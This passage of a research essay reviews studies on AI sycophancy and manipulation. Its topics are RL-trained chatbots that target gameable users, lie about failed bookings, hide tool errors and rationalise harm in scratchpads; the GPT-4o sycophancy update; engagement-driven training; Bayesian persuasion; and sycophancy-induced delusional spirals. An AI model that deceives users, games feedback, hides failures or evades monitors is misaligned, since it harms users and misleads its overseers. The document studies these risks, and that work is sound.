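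A harmful reply gains 6 points with a gameable user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it raises the model's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. The model starts from odds of 1 to 49 that a user is gameable, so by Bayes' rule, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others to make the harmful reply worthwhile.

Notes that call a user gullible are an unusually convenient cue. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Another version had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The model had difficulty telling users apart after one message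 but did so easily over two turns.

When the opening situations were identical, the model could tell gameable users from others only through the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. With 2% gameable users, the losses from errors at that rate would far exceed the gains from targeting in the invented example, so a model with such weak information would presumably learn to avoid the harmful behavior. A chatbot that remembers its users has better information about which of them are gameable.

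### Why standard tests miss the harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test adds the user's guess to a quiz question and checks whether the model's accuracy changes. The other has the model give feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, and checks whether the feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model complete sentences and scores how toxic the completions are. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when all users were gameable. In therapy talk with 2% gameable users, the differences from the original model disappeared.

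A quiz question does not come with notes about a gullible user, so it never triggers the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and only a particular input triggers, although here ordinary training created it. The tests also cover a narrower behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. A chatbot can politely encourage a gambler without endorsing any false statement.

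Some of the harmful behaviour carried over to new settings, so the low scores do not mean that the models had learned only a few narrow habits. A model trained on advice about actions consistently lied about bookings.

Testing the model on conversations like those in training works better, but only the company that trained it can easily do this. The result also depends on the judge. In the experiments without notes about gullibility, GPT-4o-mini did not rate encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful, although it did when its input showed that the user was gullible. A developer could also compare replies to pairs of users who differ in one trait, as with the restaurant owner, but would have to guess the right trait, and few people would think to test favourite colours.

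### Safeguards that backfired

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues added examples from public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk. The models did score better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

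In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination, without mentioning that the booking tool had failed. This is harder to catch than a nonexistent ticket, which the user will eventually discover, because a user who has lost interest in the trip may never learn of the failure. The judge had the relevant information, since it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

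In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline cases that the judge had rated acceptable. A filter that assesses conversations one at a time can apparently let through many small steps toward harmful behavior.

Reading the model's reasoning may not be a reliable check on its behavior. Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private scratchpad, which it had not used in training, and told it to examine its motives before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the scratchpad included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Others dismissed the doctors or misread their warning. The researchers call this "RL-induced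 motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do.

In a few scratchpads, the model stated an aim of exploiting the user, but this is weak evidence of intent because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply. The change in its advice to the restaurant owner is better evidence, since only his traits had changed. Even so, the model could have learned to associate certain traits with certain replies without having any plan. Most of the reasoning expressed concern for the user's wellbeing, which is a practical problem for anyone monitoring the model.

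### How realistic the users are

The simulated users rewarded harmful behavior because the researchers told them to. For example, the instructions for rating overspending said that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the booking setting, the researchers also told the chatbot that users could not see error messages. The experiments therefore cannot show how often real training would produce harmful behavior.

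Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that turn out well. They reply that the simulation only needs to be accurate for a small minority of users, because a model can learn to identify them during training. They add that real people's ratings may be unreliable because people like agreement, rate replies before the consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. Some users may also deliberately reward bad behaviour, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

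Experiments like these on real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. Williams and colleagues instead cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides better evidence about ordinary users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Users gave ratings well below average when they had visibly acted against their own values, often because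 they already regretted doing so.

These results support the claim that people approve of some harmful replies, at least until they see the consequences. They do not show that the same users would have given a more careful reply a lower rating. Vulnerable users are also not necessarily gameable. One in 300 is a smaller share than the 2% in the experiments.

*Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which predicts human judgements and supplies the reward in training. Selecting the reply it scored highest out of up to 32 for each of 360 invented prompts did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. Standard training may therefore be safer than training on raw ratings, but this preference model did not correct the problem.

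Live users can also expose gaming that a simulation would miss. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding model that Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers fixed both problems, and argue that people trying to get work done are hard to fool, so each attempt at gaming becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, which users can run, but a gambler who is pleased with the chatbot's encouragement has no reason to report it.

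### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings because OpenAI made several changes at once.

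A small calculation shows how a modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a sycophantic reply 1 point below an honest one, users' ratings score it 2 points above, and the ratings have weight $w$ in the total. The sycophantic reply then has an advantage of

$$\Delta = 2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1.$$

This training commonly uses a penalty of strength $\beta$ to keep the model close to an earlier version. The best policy then multiplies the earlier version's odds of a sycophantic reply by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a weight of 0.2 on ratings cuts those odds to about a seventh, and a weight of 0.4 makes them 2.7 times as high.

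The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. The company had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the user trial was unlikely to catch a fault that raised approval.

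OpenAI recognised the problem within days, but it would have been much less noticeable if the update had targeted its flattery at only a few susceptible users. OpenAI also reported that the chatbot's memory of its users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Users disagree about whether sycophancy is a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user who could no longer tell what was real, and another who thought that validation from ChatGPT had clearly helped someone through a divorce.

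OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who later regret having been flattered. But rewarding long-term satisfaction can also give a system an incentive to make users easier to satisfy, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed.

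### Training for engagement since then

Companies have continued to train chatbots on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes the Meta experiment in which a chatbot learned to say "bye" too often. In a live test, the strongest version raised "love" reactions by 28%. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted "love" reactions also penalised some justified refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with "love". The developers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this, so the outcome again depended on the balance between rewards.

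Other researchers use simulated users much as Williams and colleagues did, but to build more engaging systems. One task in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) measures engagement by how much money the simulated user agrees to donate, which makes engaging a user the same as persuading them.

The largest published example is Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, and Meta released eight of them to the public after the launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long randomised tests, with active users engaging up to 19.4% more.

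The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Users' own behaviour played a smaller part, with predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up helping to select training examples. Judged by the learned reward, the twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, yet the engagement of active users fell by 2.9%. The developers now try to keep that win rate below 65%. This guards against a reward model that predicts engagement badly, but a version that raised engagement by making people dependent would still pass.

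Nie and colleagues do not report that the characters manipulated anyone, but their main measures of the replies would be unlikely to reveal manipulation. These measures include positive sentiment, unnecessary refusals and a "preachy" tone, and a warning to a gambler might well count as preachy. Training optimised one reply at a time, but the developers also used the week-long tests to choose between training methods, and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced more engagement. This choice resembles the outer loop of selection that Krueger and colleagues tested. It could favour a version that makes users more attached over a week, even if training did not reward any single reply for doing so.

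## A sender who knows more than the user

An AI system often has information its user lacks, such as which road is clear or which product will soon break. It can influence the user without lying, by choosing what to reveal. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how far a "sender" can influence a "receiver" who knows exactly what the sender is doing and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

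### The prosecutor and the judge

In the main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 point for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5 and, by assumption, also if it is exactly 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 point for any conviction. He chooses the investigation, for instance which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

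Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones:

| Defendant | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30% of cases) | 30% | 0% |
| Innocent (70% of cases) | 30% | 40% |

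After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts in 60% of cases, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Her knowledge does not protect her because Bayes' rule only requires her beliefs to average out to the starting probability, which they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor can choose how to spread them around that average, and does so in a way that leaves her certain of innocence when she acquits and only just willing to convict when she does. If she needed a probability of $c$ to convict, the same reasoning would give a conviction rate of at most $0.3/c$.

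The judge's verdict is right 70% of the time with or without the investigation, compared with 100% if the investigation revealed the truth. Ignoring the prosecutor would not help her, because an incriminating result is real evidence. The investigation benefits only the prosecutor, and it harms the innocent people the judge convicts.

All this depends on commitment, where the sender fixes a rule for what to reveal and cannot depart from it later. If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him, so the reporting law helps him. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver would benefit the sender more.

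Few AI systems bind themselves like this, but a sender may not need to. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results she likes. In one of their examples, a customer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buys only if the probability that it is good reaches 3/4. Suppose each test passes every good product and 20% of bad ones, and after each test there is a 50% chance that the seller cannot run another. The seller shows the customer a pass if she gets one, but the customer does not know how many tests the seller ran.

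A pass on a single test would normally raise the probability that the product is good to 5/6. The customer allows for hidden failures, so a pass raises it only to 3/4, and he buys. A bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so he buys in 2/3 of all cases, which is exactly what the seller could achieve with full commitment. Arieli and Stewart prove that this holds quite generally if the sender can always run at least one test, cannot fake results, and faces a receiver who can respond to unexpected evidence in a way the sender dislikes. Their result describes the equilibrium that is best for the sender, and other equilibria may exist. Under these conditions, making sellers register every test in advance would not by itself reduce their influence on a rational customer.

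### Advice over many steps

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, extend the idea to an MDP. In the earlier models the AI system acted on a person. Here the person acts and the system only advises, as a navigation app does. The app announces its signalling strategy at the start, and then each step goes as follows:

1. Chance draws an external fact $\theta$, such as the traffic on each road, from a distribution that both sides know.
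2. The app observes $\theta$ and sends a signal according to its strategy.
3. The user updates their belief about $\theta$ and chooses an action.
4. Both receive rewards, which depend on the state, $\theta$ and the action, and the state changes.

A short-sighted user looks only at the reward for the current step. For each state, the app can work out which advice the user would follow and treat those pieces of advice as its actions in an ordinary MDP. A computer can then find the app's best strategy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

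A far-sighted user also considers what the app will reveal later, so advice in one state affects what the user does in another. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the app's best strategy against such a user is NP-hard. When many states involve uncertainty, no efficient method can guarantee the app more than a small fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP.

They illustrate the difference with an abstract example, which fits an app that gives betting tips. A user can bet on one of two equally likely outcomes, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or take a safe 0.1. The app knows the outcome and earns 1 point when the user wins. After a bet, the user can go back for another, or make a purchase worth 0.1 to the user and 10 to the app. Each step counts half as much as the one before. The app's payoffs are:

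| Strategy | Short-sighted user | Far-sighted user |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 0 | 0 |
| Always correct tips | 1 + 10/2 = 6 | 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 |
| Tips that are right 55% of the time | 0.55 + 10/2 = 5.55 | 5.55 |
| Correct tips, which stop for good if the user does not buy | 6 | 6 |

The far-sighted user never buys from an honest app, because the next correct tip is worth more than the purchase. This gives the app a reason to make its tips worse or to threaten to withdraw them. Threatening to withdraw them works in general. Gan and colleagues first find the app's best strategy for advising a user who plans ahead but expects no further advice, which is an easy problem. The app then follows that strategy and stops advising forever if the user disobeys once, so a far-sighted user does best to obey. *Information Bargaining* (2025) identifies this as a "grim trigger", a strategy from the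 theory of repeated games.

The threat is not always the app's best strategy, but the hardness result offers users little protection because it covers only strategies that depend on the current state or on a limited memory. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that strategies using the whole history can give the sender a higher reward, and that a computer can find a nearly optimal one in polynomial time when the number of steps is fixed. The method replaces the history with a single number, a promise about how much reward the receiver will get from now on. The sender has to keep these promises, since otherwise the receiver would have no reason to follow the advice.

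Gan and colleagues also ran simulations on randomly generated problems. When the sender's and user's rewards were unrelated or partly aligned, the best signalling strategy gave the sender nearly as much reward as choosing the user's actions directly. The simulated users reasoned perfectly and knew the sender's strategy.

### When the sender cannot see what the receiver believes

So far, the sender has known how the receiver will respond. Suppose instead that the judge is equally likely to be lenient, convicting if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, or strict, convicting only if it is at least 0.6. The original investigation leads to convictions in 60% of cases with a lenient judge and none with a strict one, an average of 30%. An investigation that incriminates only 2/7 of the innocent raises an incriminated defendant's probability of guilt to 0.6, and leads to convictions in 50% of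 cases with either judge. Because the prosecutor doesn't know which judge he faces, he does better with the more accurate investigation, and a lenient judge is now right 80% of the time.

But if the same judge hears many cases, he can try the original investigation and see whether she convicts. Once he learns from her verdicts that she is lenient, he can keep using it, and her accuracy falls back to 70%.

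Venkatesh S., Bang and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding*, model this kind of repeated persuasion as a POMDP. The sender cannot observe the receiver's current belief or a fixed trait $z$, such as caution or trust in the sender. In each round, the receiver's new belief comes from

$$p(b_i \mid b_{i-1}, \rho_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, q_i, z, \pi_i),$$

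where $b_{i-1}$, $\rho_{i-1}$ and $a_{i-1}$ are the receiver's previous belief, reward and action, $q_i$ is the new signal and $\pi_i$ is the signalling strategy for that round. This response model need not follow Bayes' rule, and the sender does not know it. In the POMDP, the hidden part of the state is the receiver's belief and trait, the observations are the record of past rounds and the current facts, and an action is a choice of signalling strategy. Venkatesh S. and colleagues prove that the best policy in this POMDP is also the best way to persuade the receiver.

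In one example, a warehouse manager sends workers messages ranging from "extremely cautious" to "at ease". A risk-averse worker may take a cautious message to mean that demand is high, while a risk-seeking one may discount it. If the manager's records come from an old messaging strategy, comparing outcomes after different messages can give misleading results, because the workers' hidden beliefs affect both what happens next and what the records contain.

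Venkatesh S. and colleagues propose to correct for this by using observations from successive rounds as stand-ins for the hidden state. In principle, a company could then estimate how well a new strategy would work without trying it on anyone, and an auditor with the same records could estimate how much influence a strategy has. But the method requires certain matrices of probabilities to be invertible, so there must be as many possible observations as states. This condition is hard to meet here because each state consists of an observation plus a belief and a trait. The paper reports no experiments.

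The receiver may also have sources that the sender cannot see. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who has to learn over many rounds how such a source affects the receiver's decisions. If the judge also heard from an independent witness, an incriminating result could be insufficient to convict, and the prosecutor would have to allow for that when designing the investigation.

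### A platform that recognises glossy products first

The receivers in most of these models know the sender's strategy. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a user who doesn't know it. An online platform sells products that are either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Some bad products are "glossy" at first, meaning that their faults don't show yet. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that arrange early successes for new players.

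At each moment, the platform offers one product at a price. A user who buys it may receive bad news, which proves that the product is bad:

- A good product never produces bad news.
- A bad product that is not glossy produces it at rate $\gamma$.
- A bad product that is glossy produces none until the gloss wears off, which happens at rate $\rho$.

The user knows that some products are glossy, but not which ones. As long as no bad news arrives, the user's probability $\mu$ that the product is good rises:

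$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \mu(1-\mu)(1-\lambda_t)\gamma,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the probability that the product is still glossy if it is bad. The more likely it is that gloss is hiding bad news, the less the user learns from hearing none. The platform charges exactly $\mu$, the most the user will pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare a platform without AI to one with it. Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product with the highest $\mu$ until bad news arrives, then the next highest, and so on. The price equals a correct estimate of the product's value, so the user breaks even on average. With AI, the platform can tell from data on similar people which products are glossy for this user at the start. The user does not realise this and learns nothing from the platform's choice of product.

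Suppose a platform can offer either of two products. Each has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products start out glossy. The platform sees that product A is glossy and therefore bad. Product B is not glossy, which raises its chance of being good to 2/3. The user still considers them equally likely to be good. If gloss never wore off, A would never produce bad news, and its price would climb from 0.5 towards 0.67 although it is worthless. B would have a one-in-three chance of producing bad news, which would reduce its price to zero. The platform would therefore offer A. If gloss wore off almost at once, A would be certain to produce bad news, and the platform would do better with B.

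In general, when gloss is sufficiently short-lived, the platform's extra data increases its profits, the user's welfare and total welfare. When gloss lasts long enough, the data still increases profits but reduces both the user's welfare and total welfare. The theorems don't cover the cases in between.

When gloss is long-lasting, having more products to choose from can also hurt the user. If each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, as in the example, the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products reduces the user's welfare when there are already enough of them and the user has little prior information to tell them apart.

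These results depend on the strong assumptions that users learn what a product was worth to them only through bad news, and that they never become suspicious of the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how long gloss lasts for any real product, so the model cannot show whether a given platform's data helps or harms its users.

They do note that if users drew conclusions from the platform's offers, there is one equilibrium in which users would treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its extra data at all, even to steer users away from bad products when gloss is short-lived.

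Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting data collection, telling users how platforms use their data, and encouraging competition. Brookings' summary of the work, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, expresses doubt about several remedies. Regulators may lack the detailed information that platforms have, users may not change their behaviour when warned, and competing platforms would not necessarily manipulate less.

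### Is it manipulation if the receiver knows?

The platform's user pays for worthless products because they do not know what the platform knows about gloss, and most people would readily call this manipulation. It is harder to say whether the judge is manipulated, because she knows the prosecutor's aim and strategy and reasons correctly.

On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the prosecutor does not manipulate her. In an influential version of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, the target also could not easily become aware of the influence. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, similarly holds that someone who argues sincerely for a conclusion but deliberately leaves out relevant facts can manipulate the listener, but that it is harder to call this manipulation if the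 listener has good reason to expect omissions. Jurors have such a reason when a court has told them that lawyers may not present some kinds of evidence. A listener who expects omissions can allow for them, look elsewhere or decline to listen.

The judge is also no worse off than she would be with no investigation. In a single decision, a receiver who understands the sender's strategy can always ignore the signal, so on average it cannot make her worse off. An account of manipulation that requires harm to the target would therefore not count the prosecutor as a manipulator either, unless it compares his investigation with one that reveals the truth. Under that comparison, he lowers the judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

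The betting app's threat could be called manipulation even though it works only if the user knows about it, because guilt trips and nagging also work openly. The Stanford entry lists a similar tactic, in which someone makes clear that they will withdraw their friendship unless they get their way. But a shop assistant who stops giving free advice to someone who never buys anything may only be bargaining.

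Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves describe the sender as having "the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". The prosecutor could have chosen a test that revealed the truth, but he chose one that incriminates innocent people because it gets more convictions. Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence does not settle whether he manipulates the judge. He does not care whether the verdict is just, but he must care whether he gives her a reason to convict, because she will not convict without one. Such influence may instead be wrong without being manipulation. Mitchell argues that even rational persuasion can be wrongful, and that online settings make this more likely.

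The argument that the judge is not manipulated is strong, but it applies to few real users, because they would have to know the signalling strategy and work out what each signal implies. A notice in the terms of service that "recommendations may reflect commercial interests" neither discloses the strategy nor helps users interpret a signal. If the judge took every incriminating result as proof of guilt, the prosecutor could order an investigation that incriminated everyone, and the judge would convict every defendant even though only 30% were guilty.

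Comparing her with the judge who understands the strategy separates the effect of misunderstanding it from the effect of the prosecutor's control over the evidence. Understanding the strategy reduces convictions from 100% to 60% and raises accuracy from 30% to 70%. A researcher could make the same comparison with real users by explaining a system's strategy to a random half of them and checking whether they decide differently. The remaining convictions come from the prosecutor's control over the evidence, which explanation cannot change. To reduce them, the judge would need a more informative investigation or evidence from someone else. Similarly, a user whose chatbot mentions only the true facts they will like would need a more informative chatbot or another source.

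## An agreeable chatbot and a perfectly rational user

Some people have come out of long conversations with chatbots holding dangerous beliefs, even though a chatbot that simply agrees with its user isn't steering the user toward a particular action, as the prosecutor and the betting app were. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases of "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiralling".

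Many people blame the chatbots' sycophancy, but the users' bad reasoning could also be at fault. To separate the two explanations, Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who makes no reasoning errors.

### One round of conversation

The user is unsure about a fact $H$. In one example, $H=1$ means that vaccines are safe and $H=0$ that they are dangerous. The truth is $H=1$, but neither the user nor the bot knows this. Each round has four steps:

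1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws $k$ pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. The bot reports one item. With probability $1-\pi$ it is impartial, and truthfully reports an item picked at random. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic, and reports whatever would most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the report is true.
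4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

If $\rho$ is the bot's report, the last step is

$$p_{t+1}(H) \propto p'(\rho \mid H)\, p_t(H),$$

where $p'(\rho \mid H)$ is how likely she thinks the bot would be to make this report if $H$ were the case. The prime marks her picture of the bot, which can differ from its actual policy. A "naive" user assumes that the bot is always impartial. (Here $\pi$ is the sycophancy rate, not a policy.)

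A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if the user assigns the false answer a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ within $T$ rounds. Chandra and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1% and $T$ to 100. The threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

### Twelve items to certainty

In the simulations, the user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and the bot draws two items per round. Each item points to safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. An item that points to danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so a naive user multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5 when she hears one, and divides them by 1.5 when she hears an item that points to safety. When she has heard $n$ more items for danger than for safety, her odds are $1.5^n$ to 1. Eleven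 net items bring her to 98.9%, and a twelfth takes her past the threshold, to 99.2%.

An impartial bot rarely gets her there. Since 60% of its items point to the truth, the chance of ever reaching a lead of 12 for the false answer is $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%, even in an endless conversation. Sycophancy makes the next item depend on what she already believes. The likelihoods give these chances that the next item will support the false answer:

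| Bot | User sure of the false answer | Undecided user | User sure of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Makes random claims half the time | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Sycophantic half the time, may invent claims | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| Sycophantic half the time, true items only | 52% | 40% | 28% |

The bots in the second and third rows are equally likely to mislead an undecided user. They differ only once she starts to lean towards one answer, because the sycophantic bot then supports that answer more often. If it supports the false answer more than half the time when she is sure of it, her false belief tends to sustain itself. For a bot that may invent claims, this happens at any sycophancy rate above 1/6.

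Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With the naive user, spirals were significantly more common at $\pi = 0.1$ than with an impartial bot, and their rate reached 50% at $\pi = 1$. At that setting the user gets no real information and is equally likely to become certain of either answer. But her first statement affects which one. By the arithmetic above, about 74% of the time she ends up certain of the opinion she voiced first.

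A bot that made random claims also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophant at every value of $\pi$ above 0. At $\pi = 1$, the random bot would lead the user to the false answer in about 23% of 100-round conversations, compared with 50% for the sycophant. The difference comes entirely from the feedback between the user's opinions and the sycophant's replies.

Chandra and colleagues report that the pattern does not depend strongly on the settings, although a user who initially leans towards the truth spirals less often. They cite measurements of 50% to 70% for several leading models as a rough guide to real values of $\pi$. Those measurements come from medical and mathematical questions, so they are a weak basis for predicting how often a conversation about vaccines would go wrong.

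### A bot that tells only the truth

One remedy is to stop the bot from inventing evidence, for example by making it retrieve and cite sources. But a truthful sycophantic bot still chooses which of its two items of evidence to mention. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can support her if either item points that way, which happens $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. With this restriction, a false belief sustains itself only if $\pi$ is above about 0.42.

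Restricting the bot to true statements reduced spirals in the simulations, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot, again from $\pi = 0.1$ upwards. Chandra and colleagues gave the bot only two items to choose from, a number they picked for convenience. With ten, it could find a true item to support the false view 99.4% of the time, so the restriction would make almost no difference. A chatbot that can search the web usually has more than two facts available, so these simulations may well overstate how much truthfulness helps.

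### A user who knows that the bot may flatter her

The naive user goes wrong because she treats selected evidence as a fair sample. Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often it does so. She starts out considering every value of $\pi$ equally likely, then updates her estimates of $\pi$ and $H$ together. If the replies keep matching what she has just said, she infers the bot is sycophantic and gives its evidence less weight.

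The informed user spirals much less often than the naive user. When the bot may invent claims, her risk is significantly higher than with an impartial bot for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and falls from 0.6 onwards because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. When the bot is limited to true statements, her risk keeps rising with $\pi$ and is significantly higher once $\pi$ reaches 0.2. The truthful sycophant is more effective against her than the one that invents claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting truths is harder to detect statistically.

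The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title covers two results of very different sizes. Bayes' rule limits how often a user with a correct picture of the bot can be badly wrong. If she starts undecided, she can reach 99% confidence in a false answer in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The naive user's risk can reach 50%. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from the user misunderstanding the bot's policy. The remaining risk could still matter. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

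A warning label or a notice in the terms of service would not be enough to close that gap. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

### Harm without a goal

Chandra and colleagues stress that the sycophantic bot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer. If she changes her mind, the bot supports her new opinion just as readily. It also does not plan ahead, so rewarding each reply separately would not remove the spiral, which comes from the feedback loop between the bot and the user.

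The bot intends to validate the user, in a limited sense, but it does not intend the spiral. The test described earlier is to change the effects of a system's actions and see if its policy adapts. The bot chooses each sycophantic reply for its effect on her belief in the opinion she has just stated. If the evidence did not affect her, the bot would no longer have a reason to prefer that reply. But if the replies stopped adding up over time, so that no spiral could occur, its policy would stay exactly the same.

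A definition of manipulation that requires the system to intend the final harm would exclude this case. Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence would probably include it, at least for the bot that invents claims, since that bot generates them without regard to their truth. The developer could also be held responsible for recklessness, particularly if they know about the loop and leave it in place. I think the case is a good reason not to make intent a condition for testing a system, because auditors looking for a plan to mislead would find none.

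Agreement can also be strategic. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable in the user's field as its advertising promises. The company gets no reward for agreement itself. If users check answers at a constant rate, its best policy is to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what users believe. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, this sensible habit gives the company a reason to avoid surprising them, and every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers.

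### How people respond in experiments

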